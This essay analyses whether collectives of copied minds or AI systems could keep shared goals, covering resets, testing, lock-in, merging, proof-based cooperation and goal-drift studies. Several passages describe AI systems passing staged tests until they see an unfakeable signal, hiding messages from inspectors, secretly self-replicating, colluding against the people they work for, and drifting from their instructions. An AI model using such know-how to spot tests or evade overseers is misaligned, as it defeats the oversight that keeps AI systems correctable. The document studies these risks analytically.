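Shulman first argues that copying could make uploads more productive. People get tired, distracted and bored, so their output varies a lot over a day. A group of uploads could save a member's state regularly, find the state in which that member worked best, and start a copy from it whenever a short job came up. When the job was done, the group would delete the copy and use its computer to run a fresh copy. Shulman thinks this might increase output several-fold for tasks that take less than an hour. For a longer task, the group could save a new state once a copy had learned what the task required, then run copies from that state to do parts of the task.

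The gains from training could be larger still. A group could teach a million copies of one member by different methods, use the best learners as templates for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also change the emulation software to mimic the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Most of these changes would do harm, but the group could discard the failures. Some improvements would work only on the brain where the group found them, so a lineage that experimented more would pull further ahead of the others.

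All this would mean deleting enormous numbers of minds, and an upload that wanted to live would try to escape. The gains would therefore go to groups whose members accepted deletion for the group's sake.

In an unregulated market, uploads would multiply until their wages barely covered the rent on their computers. A group with even a small advantage could then outbid everyone else for computers, and uploads that insisted on staying alive could no longer afford to run. A country could ban the practice, but if economies doubled every few weeks, as Shulman thinks possible, a rival that allowed it would soon be much richer and better armed.

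Members' willingness to sacrifice themselves would also affect decisions about war. Suppose a country can destroy its enemy by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of its own inhabitants. This would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism could rebuild its computers with the spoils and restore its members from saved files, so they might regard the loss as no worse than routine deletions. Groups with strong internal loyalty might therefore be more dangerous to one another, including when they are lineages within the same collective.

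The market part of this argument is weaker now, because it depends on uploads being the best workers available. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrived. Human uploading is still decades away and AI agents already prove major theorems, so uploads may never dominate the labour market. A government or company could still choose to build a superorganism, and the question would then be whether its members stayed loyal.

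### Testing a mind before copying it

A saved state has fixed motives. A group could start a copy from it, question the copy for weeks, put it in staged situations and inspect its software as it ran. The group could then delete that copy and try a different test on a new one, which would remember nothing of the earlier tests. The results would apply to every later copy, at least when it started.

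Hanson adds that uploads would agree to spend some of their time in simulations they could not distinguish from reality. An upload that was offered a bribe, or found an unguarded server, would then suspect a test and behave well. This would help keep order, but it would make the tests harder to interpret, since a copy that behaves well because it suspects a test may not do so once it is sure the opportunity is real.

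Identical copies would also have identical weaknesses. An argument that could turn one copy against the group could probably turn every other copy started from the same state. An enemy who stole the upload's file could search for such an argument with the same kind of tests the group runs.

Even a well-tested copy would change as it gained experience. Shulman's remedy is for members to consent to being deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies of the saved state. A superorganism that reset its staff this way could fill an army, a police force and a civil service with billions of copies that all had the same motives. It could assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. Shulman notes that such a force could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent tyranny.

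An upload that cares only about its own future still has a reason to want its copies to be loyal to one another. Suppose A is about to become two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both. A's wishes are most likely to come true if each copy cares about the other as much as about itself, so A has a reason to cultivate this attitude before copying. Once the copies exist, though, each may prefer that the other make the sacrifices.

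### Inspection teams made of rivals

Shulman also proposes a way for rival superorganisms to trust each other. Suppose two of them want a treaty against dangerous weapons, but each trusts only its own copies. They could form inspection teams with members from both sides and run each team inside a program that protects the inspectors from tampering and whose code anyone could read. All the inspectors would see the same sensor feeds, and each could alert the outside world without the others' consent. Their other messages would be short and public, so that nobody could hide a secret message in them. The teams would regularly return to their saved states, so neither side could use what the inspectors had seen to plan an attack.

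If more groups joined, the teams could monitor everyone for violations of the treaty, and the groups would together form a singleton. Shulman thinks uploads would have a strong reason to form one. Without it, competition would push each group to adopt software changes that raised output but risked causing insanity or altering values. The competition that created superorganisms could therefore also destroy the values their members shared.

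The teams would make cheating hard to hide, but they would not remove Fearon's commitment problem, since a group that became much stronger could openly break the treaty. To prevent this, the teams would need the power to punish violations, for example by shutting down computers, before any group became strong enough to resist. Someone would also have to check that the hardware was running the published program.

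### What resets would cost

A simple calculation can illustrate what resets would gain and lose. The numbers are invented, since nobody knows how fast copies would diverge. Suppose each copy's views lie on a scale and shift at random each month, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. In this random walk, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) grows by 1 every month. If two copies drift independently, the variance of the gap between them grows by 2 a month, so the typical gap after t months is √(2t) units.

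| Situation | Typical gap after 1 month | After 12 months | After 100 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random drift | 1.4 | 4.9 | 14 |
| Random drift with monthly resets | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Random drift, with discussion closing a tenth of the gap each month | 1.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Random drift, with jobs that also pull the copies apart by 1 unit a month | 1.7 | 13 | 101 |

Monthly resets would keep the typical gap between two copies' views to at most 1.4 units, but each copy would lose everything it learned that month. With regular discussion instead, the gap in this example would level off at a little over twice that size, but the copies would keep their memories. Different jobs could push copies much further apart than random drift, because their effects would add up instead of partly cancelling out. In a large group, even strict monthly resets would leave some outliers. Among a million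 copies, the two with the most distant views would be nearly 10 units apart after a single month.

The group could keep some of the learning if it saved one copy each month as the new template. The template would then take a random walk. After 100 months, the copies would still end each month only about 1.4 units from one another, but they would be about 10 units from the original mind. The group would have stayed united without keeping its original goals. Tests might catch the change if they could distinguish a shift in values from an improvement in judgement.

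Most of what the copies learned would still be lost, as Hanson points out in *Shulman On Superorgs*. If one copy spends a year on contract law and another on cooling systems, there may be no easy way to combine their brains into one with both skills. The group would have to pick a single version, and the one best on average might be much worse at each job than the best specialist. Separate templates for lawyers and engineers would preserve their skills, but the two professions could then diverge.

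### How far shared values can spread

Hanson also doubts that shared values would be easy to maintain, because values may be mixed up with everything else in a large mind. When the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. Hanson reads Shulman as instead treating a mind's values as a small file, and seeing no reason why using the same file in every part of a large system should take more resources than using different ones.

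Hanson's evidence is that, in evolution and in human organisations, the parts of successful units often share values closely on a small scale but much less on a large one. The parts of one brain have more consistent aims than the members of a family, and a firm has more consistent aims than a nation. The human body is a partial exception. Its some 30 trillion cells descend from a single cell and mostly cooperate, but they make no plans and cannot live elsewhere. None of the humans or organisations in this pattern could copy or reset their members, so it is only moderate evidence about uploads.

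Shared values do not guarantee coordination either. Two copies may want exactly the same outcome and still duplicate each other's work or misjudge what the other is doing. Hanson also suspects that making minds extremely loyal would make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly, because evolution and culture have already long been adapting humans to live in loyal teams.

He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits that Shulman expects from self-sacrifice. Before copying, an upload could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and would end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Farmers have long lived on similar terms, starving if their land didn't feed them. The market would favour uploads that accepted such deals peacefully, but they would not need to be devoted to a superorganism. A society with several lineages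 would need property rights anyway, to stop one lineage from robbing or enslaving another, and could easily apply the same rules among copies.

But contracts need someone to enforce them. A copy that agreed to a deadline a year ago may want to break the agreement when it arrives, and so may the copies that run the courts and the power supply. Hanson's answer therefore better explains how copies could cooperate within a working polity than what would hold the polity together. Shulman's proposal at least addresses that problem, because copies with the same values could cooperate in politics without a court above them.

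In a later note, Hanson accepts that workers copied from the same highly trained upload would agree on values more easily and could coordinate a bit better. He expects this to make organisations somewhat larger, but sees no reason to think they would grow to include everyone.

### Clans of copies

*The Age of Em* describes the society that Hanson thinks would result. He calls all the copies of one original human a clan, and expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages. Uploads would trust their clans more than people trust their families or identical twins, so they would share legal liability within the clan and bargain over wages together.

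Copies could also settle disputes in ways that humans can't. Suppose one upload has secret evidence for a decision and another is suspicious. Each makes a short-lived copy, and the two copies discuss the evidence inside a sealed computer that can send out only a yes or no. The suspicious upload learns whether the evidence would have convinced it, but doesn't learn the secret. This could remove some of the private information that, in Fearon's account, makes bargaining fail, and it would work between clans as well as within them.

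Clans have to work hard to maintain solidarity, though. They try to keep their members from arguing or competing, and Hanson thinks that copies will bond better if they avoid meeting directly. In a passage of the book that Econlib reproduces, he predicts that copies who make a plan together and then separate to carry it out will probably feel like one person, while copies who openly disagree will be more likely to see themselves as different people. Clans may therefore discourage open disagreement and dwell on shared memories of early life, which later experience can't change.

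This would be a fragile basis for a polity, because a polity has to make decisions that some members dislike. If members hid their disagreements to protect the clan's unity, its leaders might not learn how divided the clan was until some copies stopped obeying.

Hanson also expects most uploads to take their clan for granted in daily life and identify more with their job and their team. Teams would usually include members of several clans, and newly copied teams would quickly develop their own cultures. He leaves open whether copies' sense of shared identity would fade gradually as they diverged or disappear at some threshold. If it faded gradually, a clan would have time to notice and respond. He also briefly considers a variation in which clans fragment.

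Strong clans could threaten a larger collective even if they never split. Hanson thinks clan favouritism would be a worse problem than family favouritism is today, and that firms and cities would need strict rules against it. Shifting coalitions of clans might dominate politics and waste a lot of effort on lobbying. A clan with half a city's population could be as dangerous to the city as Russia was to the Soviet Union.

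In the same Econlib article, the economist Bryan Caplan doubts that uploads would form clans at all. He expects them to be robot-like workers who belong to humans and identify with their owners' interests. If so, copies with rival owners would be on opposite sides from the start, and the collective would probably divide along the same lines as its owners.

### Identical minds with conflicting goals

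A perfect copy of a goal can be a different goal. Philosophers call an aim agent-neutral if it is the same for everyone who has it, and agent-relative if it refers to the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with two principles, which in simplified form are:

- For any person p, if an act will make someone happy, p has a reason to do it.
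- For any person p, if an act will make p's friend happy, p has a reason to do it.

An agent-neutral goal gives everyone the same aim, while a goal such as helping one's friends gives different people different aims, because it depends on who holds it. Self-interest is also of this second kind. Copying an upload leaves the wording of its goals unchanged, but in the copy's goals "me" refers to the copy instead of the original. Two copies of a patriot therefore both want their country to flourish, while two copies of a miser each want the money for themselves.

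Most people have goals of both kinds. Copies of a typical person would probably agree on what the laws should be and compete over who got the fastest computer. Their goals would conflict in this way even a second after copying, so testing or resetting them for value drift would not prevent the competition. To prevent it, the group would have to choose people who cared little about their own survival, or change how they felt about it.

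How much copies would need to care about one another depends on what the group asked of them. Suppose a copy can give up one hour of computing time to provide another copy with three. It will help if it values the other's hours more than a third as much as its own. But if the group wants to replace it with a copy that will accomplish 10% more with the same computer, it will agree only if it values the other copy's life at more than 1/1.1, or about 91%, of its own. Identical twins are often generous to each other, but few would die so that a slightly more productive twin could take their place. Everyday cooperation is therefore much easier to achieve than the self-sacrifice in Shulman's superorganisms.

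Selfish copies might also cooperate because they think alike. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes an argument that Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. If two players reason alike, one player's decision to cooperate makes it more likely that the other will too. Suppose both copies in the example have to decide at the same time whether to give up an hour, and each thinks the other will make the same choice with probability q. Giving is worth 3q − 1 on average and refusing is worth 3(1 − q), so a completely selfish copy should give if q is more than two-thirds.

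Other decision theorists reject this reasoning because neither copy's choice causes the other's. Even if the reasoning is right, it applies best to new copies in identical situations, because q falls as copies diverge. It also fails if one copy already controls the power supply and the other doesn't, because the two no longer face the same choice. Most struggles over who should rule are unequal in this way.

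### Does a copy lose anything by dying?

A copy might accept deletion more readily if it believed that it would in some sense live on in the others. An argument in Parfit's *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* could support this belief. Parfit imagines a machine that records the state of every cell in your body, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on another planet. Most of us feel that the replica must either be you or be someone else. Parfit questions this by imagining that the machine replaces only some of your cells with duplicates. If there is always a definite answer to whether the resulting person is you, there must be a percentage at which replacing a few more cells makes the difference between surviving and dying, which is hard to believe.

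Parfit concludes that once we know how much of your body, memory and character the later person has, there is no deeper fact to discover. Whether we call that person you is only a choice of words. He compares this to asking whether a club that stopped meeting, and started again years later with the same name and rules, is the same club.

Parfit (1993) also considers a person whose brain is divided, with each half going into a new body. He observes that one person can't be identical with two people, but that what matters in survival need not be limited in this way. On his view, the original person would be neither of the resulting people, but dividing would be about as good as ordinary survival, because each of the two would continue the original person's mental life.

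An upload that agreed with Parfit could face being copied calmly, even if it knew that one copy would not last long. Deletion after copying is harder to accept, because Parfit's example connects an earlier person with two later ones, whereas a copy facing deletion would have to give up its life for a sibling with no memory of its recent experiences. Shulman acknowledges this gap. He cites a 2009 survey in which a little over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives replacement by a replica, but the survey did not ask about two copies living at once. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that by Parfit's own definitions, what matters in survival also holds between the two branches. The paper presents this as a problem for Parfit's argument, but a superorganism could use the conclusion to reassure its members.

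The reassurance would weaken with time. Parfit (1973) argues that the identity of persons, like that of nations, rests on continuities that are matters of degree. A copy deleted an hour after copying would lose an hour of memories that no other copy has. Shulman notes that some people might think this no worse than forgetting a night's drinking. After ten years apart, the copy would lose a decade of work and friendships. Parfit's view therefore offers much more reassurance about brief copies that do one task than about a lasting collective of long-lived ones. Hanson similarly expects uploads to accept the end of a copy made for a short task, regarding it as a part of themselves that they chose not to remember.

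People can also accept Parfit's reasoning and still be afraid to die. He admitted that his view is hard to believe, and a copy about to be deleted might find it even harder to believe.

### Merging the copies

Engineers could try to merge copies that drift apart instead of resetting them. Sotala and Valpola suggest that merging would help minds trust each other, because each could confirm that the other was committed to their common goal. Merging could also serve as an alliance between minds with different goals. They give the example of a mind that promotes Finland's economic interests and one that promotes Sweden's. A merged mind could pursue both, and there would no longer be two parties who could betray each other.

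Copies of one person should be the easiest minds to join. Sotala (2009) argues in *Individualistic upload societies realistic?* that the copies' brains would be so alike that a method of sharing knowledge between two of them would soon work for the rest. The copies would also be more willing to trust one another with a connection that could do great harm, as when a virus spreads between linked computers. If joined minds worked more efficiently, they might outcompete any uploads that stayed separate.

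The two halves of a human brain are connected by 200–250 million nerve fibres, and Sotala and Valpola think merging two brains would take at least millions of connections. For two uploads on the same computer, adding a connection between their brains might be no different from adding one within a brain. But each brain would still have to learn what the other's signals meant. Sotala and Valpola expect a biological brain to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to integrate with an artificial extension.

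Copies could instead share only their memories. A lawyer and an engineer could then pool what they had learned, which would answer Hanson's objection to a single template. Nobody knows whether memories can be transferred without the preferences that formed alongside them. If they can't, a copy that received a colleague's knowledge would also receive some of the colleague's value drift. *The Age of Em* assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood for anyone to usefully reorganise them, apart from a limited set of small changes. In that case, neither kind of merging would be possible.

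Even if merging worked, the combined mind might not be sane, or might develop preferences that neither of the originals had. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds that merge to promote communism, then discover that one favours Lenin's version and the other Mao's, and may want to separate. Other minds would refuse to merge because they valued their own identity or had promised to keep someone's secrets. A rival group could also create a mind with a hidden flaw and send it to join the merger.

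The law would have to decide whether merging a mind by force was murder, and who had to honour a contract that a merged mind signed before splitting. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether merged minds could separate at all, or whether they would reach a stage after which separation caused serious damage. Copies that merged only partly might therefore still disagree about what to do but have no safe way to separate.

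## Can a digital collective keep one set of goals for thousands of years?

A digital collective could almost certainly store a description of its goals for thousands of years. Its members are much less certain to keep acting on that description, because they would have to learn about a changing world, and learning can change what a mind wants. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that a collective could probably do both. Wolf Tivy, an editor at the magazine Palladium, argues in *God Hates Singletons* that any power that took over the world would lose both its values and its unity.

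### Storing goals without errors

Suppose a collective stores its founding law in several copies of a file. Once a year it compares the copies and corrects any that differ from the majority. Each copy has a 1% chance of damage each year, independent of the rest. With three copies, the collective loses the law only if at least two are damaged in the same year. The chance is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three would have to be damaged in the same year, and the chance drops to about 0.001%.

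| Copies | Chance of losing the law in one year | Chance over 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | More than 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.03% |

Eleven copies would keep the risk at about 0.04% for a million years. Error-correcting codes give the same protection with far less extra storage. A similar method protects calculations. Several machines perform each step, and the most common answer becomes the input to the next. The hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles it.

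All this assumes that the copies fail independently. A flood could destroy every copy in one building, so the collective would have to spread them around the world. Finnveden and colleagues argue that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy the information. Formation Research, a group that looks for ways to prevent harmful lock-in, accepts this part of the argument.

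A written law would still leave gaps. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing whole minds, either uploads or AI systems that have spent a long time learning what the founders meant. Future members could start up one of these minds, describe a dilemma and ask for a ruling.

### How a mind can change without any error

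Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. But a mind whose program runs correctly still learns, so error correction does nothing to prevent the changes that learning causes. For example, an uploaded judge who hears housing disputes for ten years might slowly become more sympathetic to tenants. Three copies of the judge who heard the same cases would probably change in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal the change. If they heard different cases, all three would end up different, with no majority version to restore.

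Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AI system's values may be too. If so, a mind can't protect its goals from change by keeping them in a separate file that learning never touches. Goals also depend on concepts that can shift. A mind ordered to protect every citizen has to decide who counts as one, and its answer may change when it first meets a copy that will exist for only an hour.

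Hunger, ageing and social pressure can change what people want. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that humans evolved to change in these ways because it was useful to our ancestors, and that designers could leave most of these tendencies out of an AI system. They expect new AI systems to be easier to keep stable than uploads, which would inherit humans' self-interest and their tendency to change their values. But both kinds of mind would need to take in new facts and arguments to do their jobs, and these can change values too.

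### Ways to limit drift

In 2010, Shulman proposed resetting workers to an earlier state. *AGI and Lock-in* also proposes using resets to protect the collective's most important decisions. When a new kind of question came up, the collective would start a fresh copy of the original mind and tell it only what it needed to know. The way someone presented the facts could still sway the answer, so the collective would give several copies the evidence in different orders. If their rulings depended on the order, the collective would know that something had gone wrong.

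Some jobs take years to learn, so frequent resets would make them impossible. A physicist could instead work under copies of itself that had spent much less time on physics. These supervisors might not know whether a new design was the best one, but they could reject any that looked dangerous.

Voting could remove effectively random changes. If each of nine judges has an independent 10% chance of ruling wrongly, the majority will be wrong only about 0.09% of the time. Voting is much less useful against mistakes that copies share. If a clever but false argument fools every copy in 5% of cases, a vote will be wrong in at least 5% of cases, however many judges take part.

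Finnveden and colleagues also suggest a central interpreter of the goals. Ordinary members would only need to want whatever the interpreter wanted, which is easier to test than a complete understanding of the founding values, and they could ask when they were unsure. This would prevent different parts of the collective from developing slightly different versions of the goals and fighting over them. A single interpreter could fail, so there might be several, who would settle their disagreements before anyone acted on their rulings.

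This would make it very important to know who the real interpreter was. A collective could split over which of two claimants was the rightful interpreter, as the Church did in the papal schism, even if no member's goals had drifted.

The most drastic way for a collective to preserve its goals is to stop asking questions that might change them. If some argument always made informed copies disagree with uninformed ones, the collective could use simple AI systems to recognise the argument and block it. It could also ban philosophy, or halt technological progress so that no new dilemmas came up. Even an incoherent set of values might survive if nobody could discover the incoherence. But a collective that stopped developing technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hope that few institutions would go this far. They also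 accept that minds that kept studying ethics might all arrive at similar values wherever they started. If so, only minds that refused to study ethics could preserve very different values.

All these measures depend on tests that can detect a disloyal mind. Testers could put it through thousands of staged crises, but it might behave well until it saw something they could not fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. To detect such a mind, they would have to read its intentions directly from its software, and nobody knows how reliable methods for doing this will become.

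Frequent resets could also weaken a regime. Formation Research suggests building regular restarts into powerful AI systems so that none of them can hold power forever. After a restart, the system's knowledge would be out of date, and others could take over. A collective that relied on resets would have to avoid resetting all its guards at once.

### Why past governments changed course

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a digital regime might keep its goals for longer than past states did, because past governments lost control for reasons that may not apply to a digital one. They discuss four of these reasons.

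The first is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it. Foreigners can also destabilise a regime just by living better. Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, because there would be no other countries.

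Governments also change when leaders age and die. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Digital leaders would not need to die, but ageing may matter less than it seems. An analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if dictators did not age.

New technology has often favoured new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end if there were no major technologies left to invent. It might end sooner if one group became so dominant that no invention could help its opponents catch up.

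Finally, rebellions can overthrow governments, usually because soldiers or police join in or stand aside. AI systems that shared the regime's goals would do neither. In Moscow in 1991, an army of such systems would have obeyed orders to attack the Russian parliament, but it would have needed to know whose orders to obey, because the coup's leaders and Yeltsin each claimed to be acting lawfully.

Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* gives a similar list of sources of change, but treats competition between societies as the one most likely to remain. Better technology would help a government control its own population, but it would help rival governments too. Karnofsky gives some reasons why this competition might end. Whoever first developed advanced AI might quickly become too strong to challenge, the major powers might divide up space by treaty, or settlements in space might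 be much easier to defend than to attack.

Karnofsky also thinks that lock-in becomes more likely as time passes, because a society that can still change could choose lock-in in any year, while a locked-in society might never get out. If the chance of choosing it were only 0.01% a year, the chance of lock-in at some point within 10,000 years would be about 63%. This argument depends heavily on escape being impossible. If locked-in societies had even a 0.1% chance of escaping each year, and could later become locked in again, societies would spend only about 9% of the time locked in over the long run.

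### Dominance and alignment

The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* depends on AI systems that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It also depends on two more demanding conditions. Someone must have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend, and the collective must have military and economic power that nobody can challenge.

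Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant collective could manage with a fairly easy version of alignment. Its AI systems would need only roughly human ability and values close to the founders'. They could be slow and expensive, because there would be no competitors. With enough loyal AI systems, the collective could assign one to watch each person. Computing power comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, so a rich society could easily afford this. Less surveillance might be enough, as long as nobody could build weapons of mass destruction or leave to found a rival power.

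Several countries could establish a dominant power without conquest by jointly designing AI systems that pursue a compromise between their goals, then giving those systems an army to enforce it. This might solve the commitment problem that Fearon described, because no single country would control the enforcer. But the countries would still have to trust one another while they built the systems, and each would be tempted to make them secretly loyal to itself.

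Dominance protects the collective from outsiders and from members who have no weapons, but not from the minds that run the army, the power supply and the tests. For protection from those minds, the argument relies entirely on their staying aligned. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure about this step than about information storage or defence. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens, and they are more confident about millions of years on Earth. They are estimating whether such a society is possible, and say much less about whether anyone would build one.

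### Do goals lose their meaning?

Tivy's first objection is that a successful set of values changes the world until the values no longer fit it. His example is American liberty, which he thinks was a clear idea in the eighteenth century and has since become ambiguous, futile or even harmful because of its own success. People cope by letting their values change. An AI system meant to govern forever by fixed values couldn't do that, and Tivy expects it to face much faster change.

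Some concepts are easier than others to apply when circumstances change. The US Constitution lets Congress raise armies and maintain a navy and doesn't mention aircraft, but hardly anyone argues that the air force is illegal. A ban on a particular weapon might stay clear for a very long time, but a promise to protect liberty or democracy would need constant interpretation, especially once voters could copy themselves before an election.

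A stored interpreter could answer such questions, and everyone could accept its answers even if there was no correct way to apply the original concept to the new case. The collective would remain united, but it would be less clear that it still had its original goals. After a thousand rulings about who counts as a voter, its democracy might be one the founders would have hated. Fresh copies of the founders could object to each ruling, but each change might look reasonable to someone who had just learned why the earlier ones were necessary.

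Tivy also expects a regime that clings to outdated values to suffer for it. This usually happens through competition, as when a better-organised neighbour conquers a country that has failed to adapt. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no such neighbour, and it could slow down the changes that made its values obsolete. Tivy's objection would therefore apply to such a regime only if the competition came from inside it.

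### Rival interests among the parts

Tivy argues that the parts of a digital collective would have conflicting practical incentives even if they agreed completely about ultimate values. Any large system needs specialised parts, such as armies, intelligence agencies and industries, and each develops its own politics. Factions can also form around different opinions about what will work. Supporters of two technologies may have to build both to find out which is better, and each group will then have land, equipment and staff to defend.

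The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 talk that such conflicts might be much weaker among digital minds. An Egyptian pharaoh who wanted more land had to send a general, who might seize the throne, and rely on officials, who might keep the taxes for themselves. Millidge thinks these coordination problems stopped ancient empires from expanding across the world. An AI system could instead send a copy of itself and stay in close contact with it, so collectives might become far larger than any human state.

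This is a good reply to the part of Tivy's argument about careers and corruption. A human general fights for a bigger budget partly because it brings status and a better job. A copy that cared only about the collective would gain nothing from a budget that another department could use better. It could still honestly disagree about which department could use the money better, because it would know much more about its own department's problems than about any other's. The collective would then need a way to decide, but members who shared its goals would have good reason to accept a decision they thought was mistaken, as long as it was not disastrous.

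Millidge expects a different danger, which he calls "mind cancer". A few members of a collective might start copying themselves for their own purposes, much as cancer cells multiply without regard for the rest of the body. This is worse than ordinary drift, because any change that makes a mind copy itself more will spread. A mind that secretly doubled its numbers every week could have a billion copies in 30 weeks. The copies would need computers, so a collective that kept track of its hardware would have a good chance of noticing. Millidge thinks the rate at which minds diverge will determine how large a collective with coherent values can become.

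### Unity without an enemy

Tivy writes that "taking over the world is fatal" because he thinks minds and states are united only while they are struggling against something outside themselves. In his view, a world power would have no outside enemy to make its factions cooperate, so they would compete and sometimes fight, and the wars would destroy any values that didn't help a faction win.

Finnveden and colleagues agree with Tivy that a world power would have no rivals, but they draw the opposite conclusion. The historical evidence on outside threats is mixed, and all of it concerns people with interests of their own. Such people may need an enemy to put up with one another. Members who already wanted the same things would have less need of one. Having no enemies is therefore most dangerous for a collective of different people, or of copies with strong self-interest, and least dangerous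 for the carefully selected minds in *AGI and Lock-in*.

Tivy can fairly answer that nobody has seen such minds. He points out that every known mind and institution changes its values, except perhaps values that only serve its own survival. But none of them could test its members thousands of times or restore them from a file, so their record is weak evidence that a collective with those abilities would fail, and no evidence that it would succeed.

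### Can minds prove that they will cooperate?

AI researchers once hoped that two systems that could read each other's code might each prove that the other would cooperate. The last part of Tivy's argument is that results by Gödel, Löb and others undermine this hope, because they suggest that no consistent system can fully model its own consequences. However, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses Löb's theorem to prove that such programs can cooperate.

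In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, one solution is for each to cooperate only with an exact copy of itself. This is fragile, because two programs that differ only by a comment would defect against each other.

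Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem breaks the circle. It says that if a system of arithmetic can prove the statement "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S itself. The argument then runs as follows:

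1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If S had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so S would be true.
3. Arithmetic can prove step 2 just from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can therefore prove S.
5. Each FairBot finds this proof, and both cooperate.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that arithmetic doesn't prove falsehoods. Two FairBots will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extends the idea to programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) reports that other researchers have since checked this kind of cooperation by computer, though how long the proofs need to be is still an open question.

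So Löb's theorem doesn't rule out cooperation between minds that can read each other, but it does support a narrower version of Tivy's point. A system can prove "if I can prove S, then S is true" only when it can already prove S, so it can't prove that its own reasoning is reliable in general. If a collective wanted a mathematical guarantee that its successors would always reason correctly, it couldn't get one from the rules they all shared. It would have to rely on strong evidence instead.

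The result also falls far short of a constitution, because proving what an AI model with billions of numbers will do is much harder than proving what FairBot, a few lines of code, will do in one game. Levine describes a way for a program to assign something like a probability to a statement it has not yet proved, which might be more practical. He also warns that AI systems that can read each other might cooperate against the people they work for. A faction within a collective could use the same methods to ensure its own members stayed loyal.

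### Can one mind explore as well as many?

Even a collective that never split might do worse than several independent collectives, because independent groups try different things. If a single government had ruled the world, Columbus would have had nobody else to ask after it turned him down.

A central authority can create some variety on purpose. To train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, DeepMind ran a league of many versions, some trained only to find weaknesses in the others. A large collective could likewise give a thousand research teams different assumptions and let them compete. It might even waste less effort than independent groups, which often unknowingly repeat one another's failures.

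Judging the results is harder. DeepMind could count which versions won, but a new theory or way of living has no such score, and good ideas often look bad for years. If one central mind decided which projects to continue, its blind spots would affect them all. The collective could use several judges with different views and let each protect projects that the others wanted to close. But those judges would need their own budgets and the right to ignore the centre, which are much of what a Soviet republic needed to leave the Soviet Union.

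Competition between independent groups also tends to preserve variety. Millidge gives the example of plankton, which compete fiercely in nearly uniform water, yet no single species has displaced the rest. When one kind becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. A collective of near-identical minds would be easy to target in this way, whether with a computer virus or a clever argument.

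A collective with fixed goals would also have to limit what it explored. It could safely compare a thousand designs for a power station, but if it let a thousand communities try out different values, some would probably come to prefer their new values to the original ones.

### How much do today's AI agents drift?

Researchers have started to measure whether AI agents keep to their goals over long tasks. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which agents managed a simulated investment fund. Each agent's standing instructions gave it one goal, such as maximising profit. It then received news and emails that favoured another goal, such as cutting carbon emissions, though nobody told it to switch.

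The drift score measured how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that each agent invested according to its goal. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93, so most of them largely abandoned it. They drifted much less when the instructions stressed that profit was their only goal. Even then, all four drifted to some degree, though the best agent kept to the goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

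Newer models drifted less. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found almost no drift over 30 simulated quarters in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. They then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had them continue it. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. Resetting a system to a fresh copy may therefore not remove the drift, because the copy would have to read its predecessor's files to do its job and could pick up the drift from them.

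*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents broke their instructions more often over time when the pressure to do so appealed to a safety-related value, such as privacy or security. A collective might therefore find it hardest to keep rules that conflict with its members' existing values.

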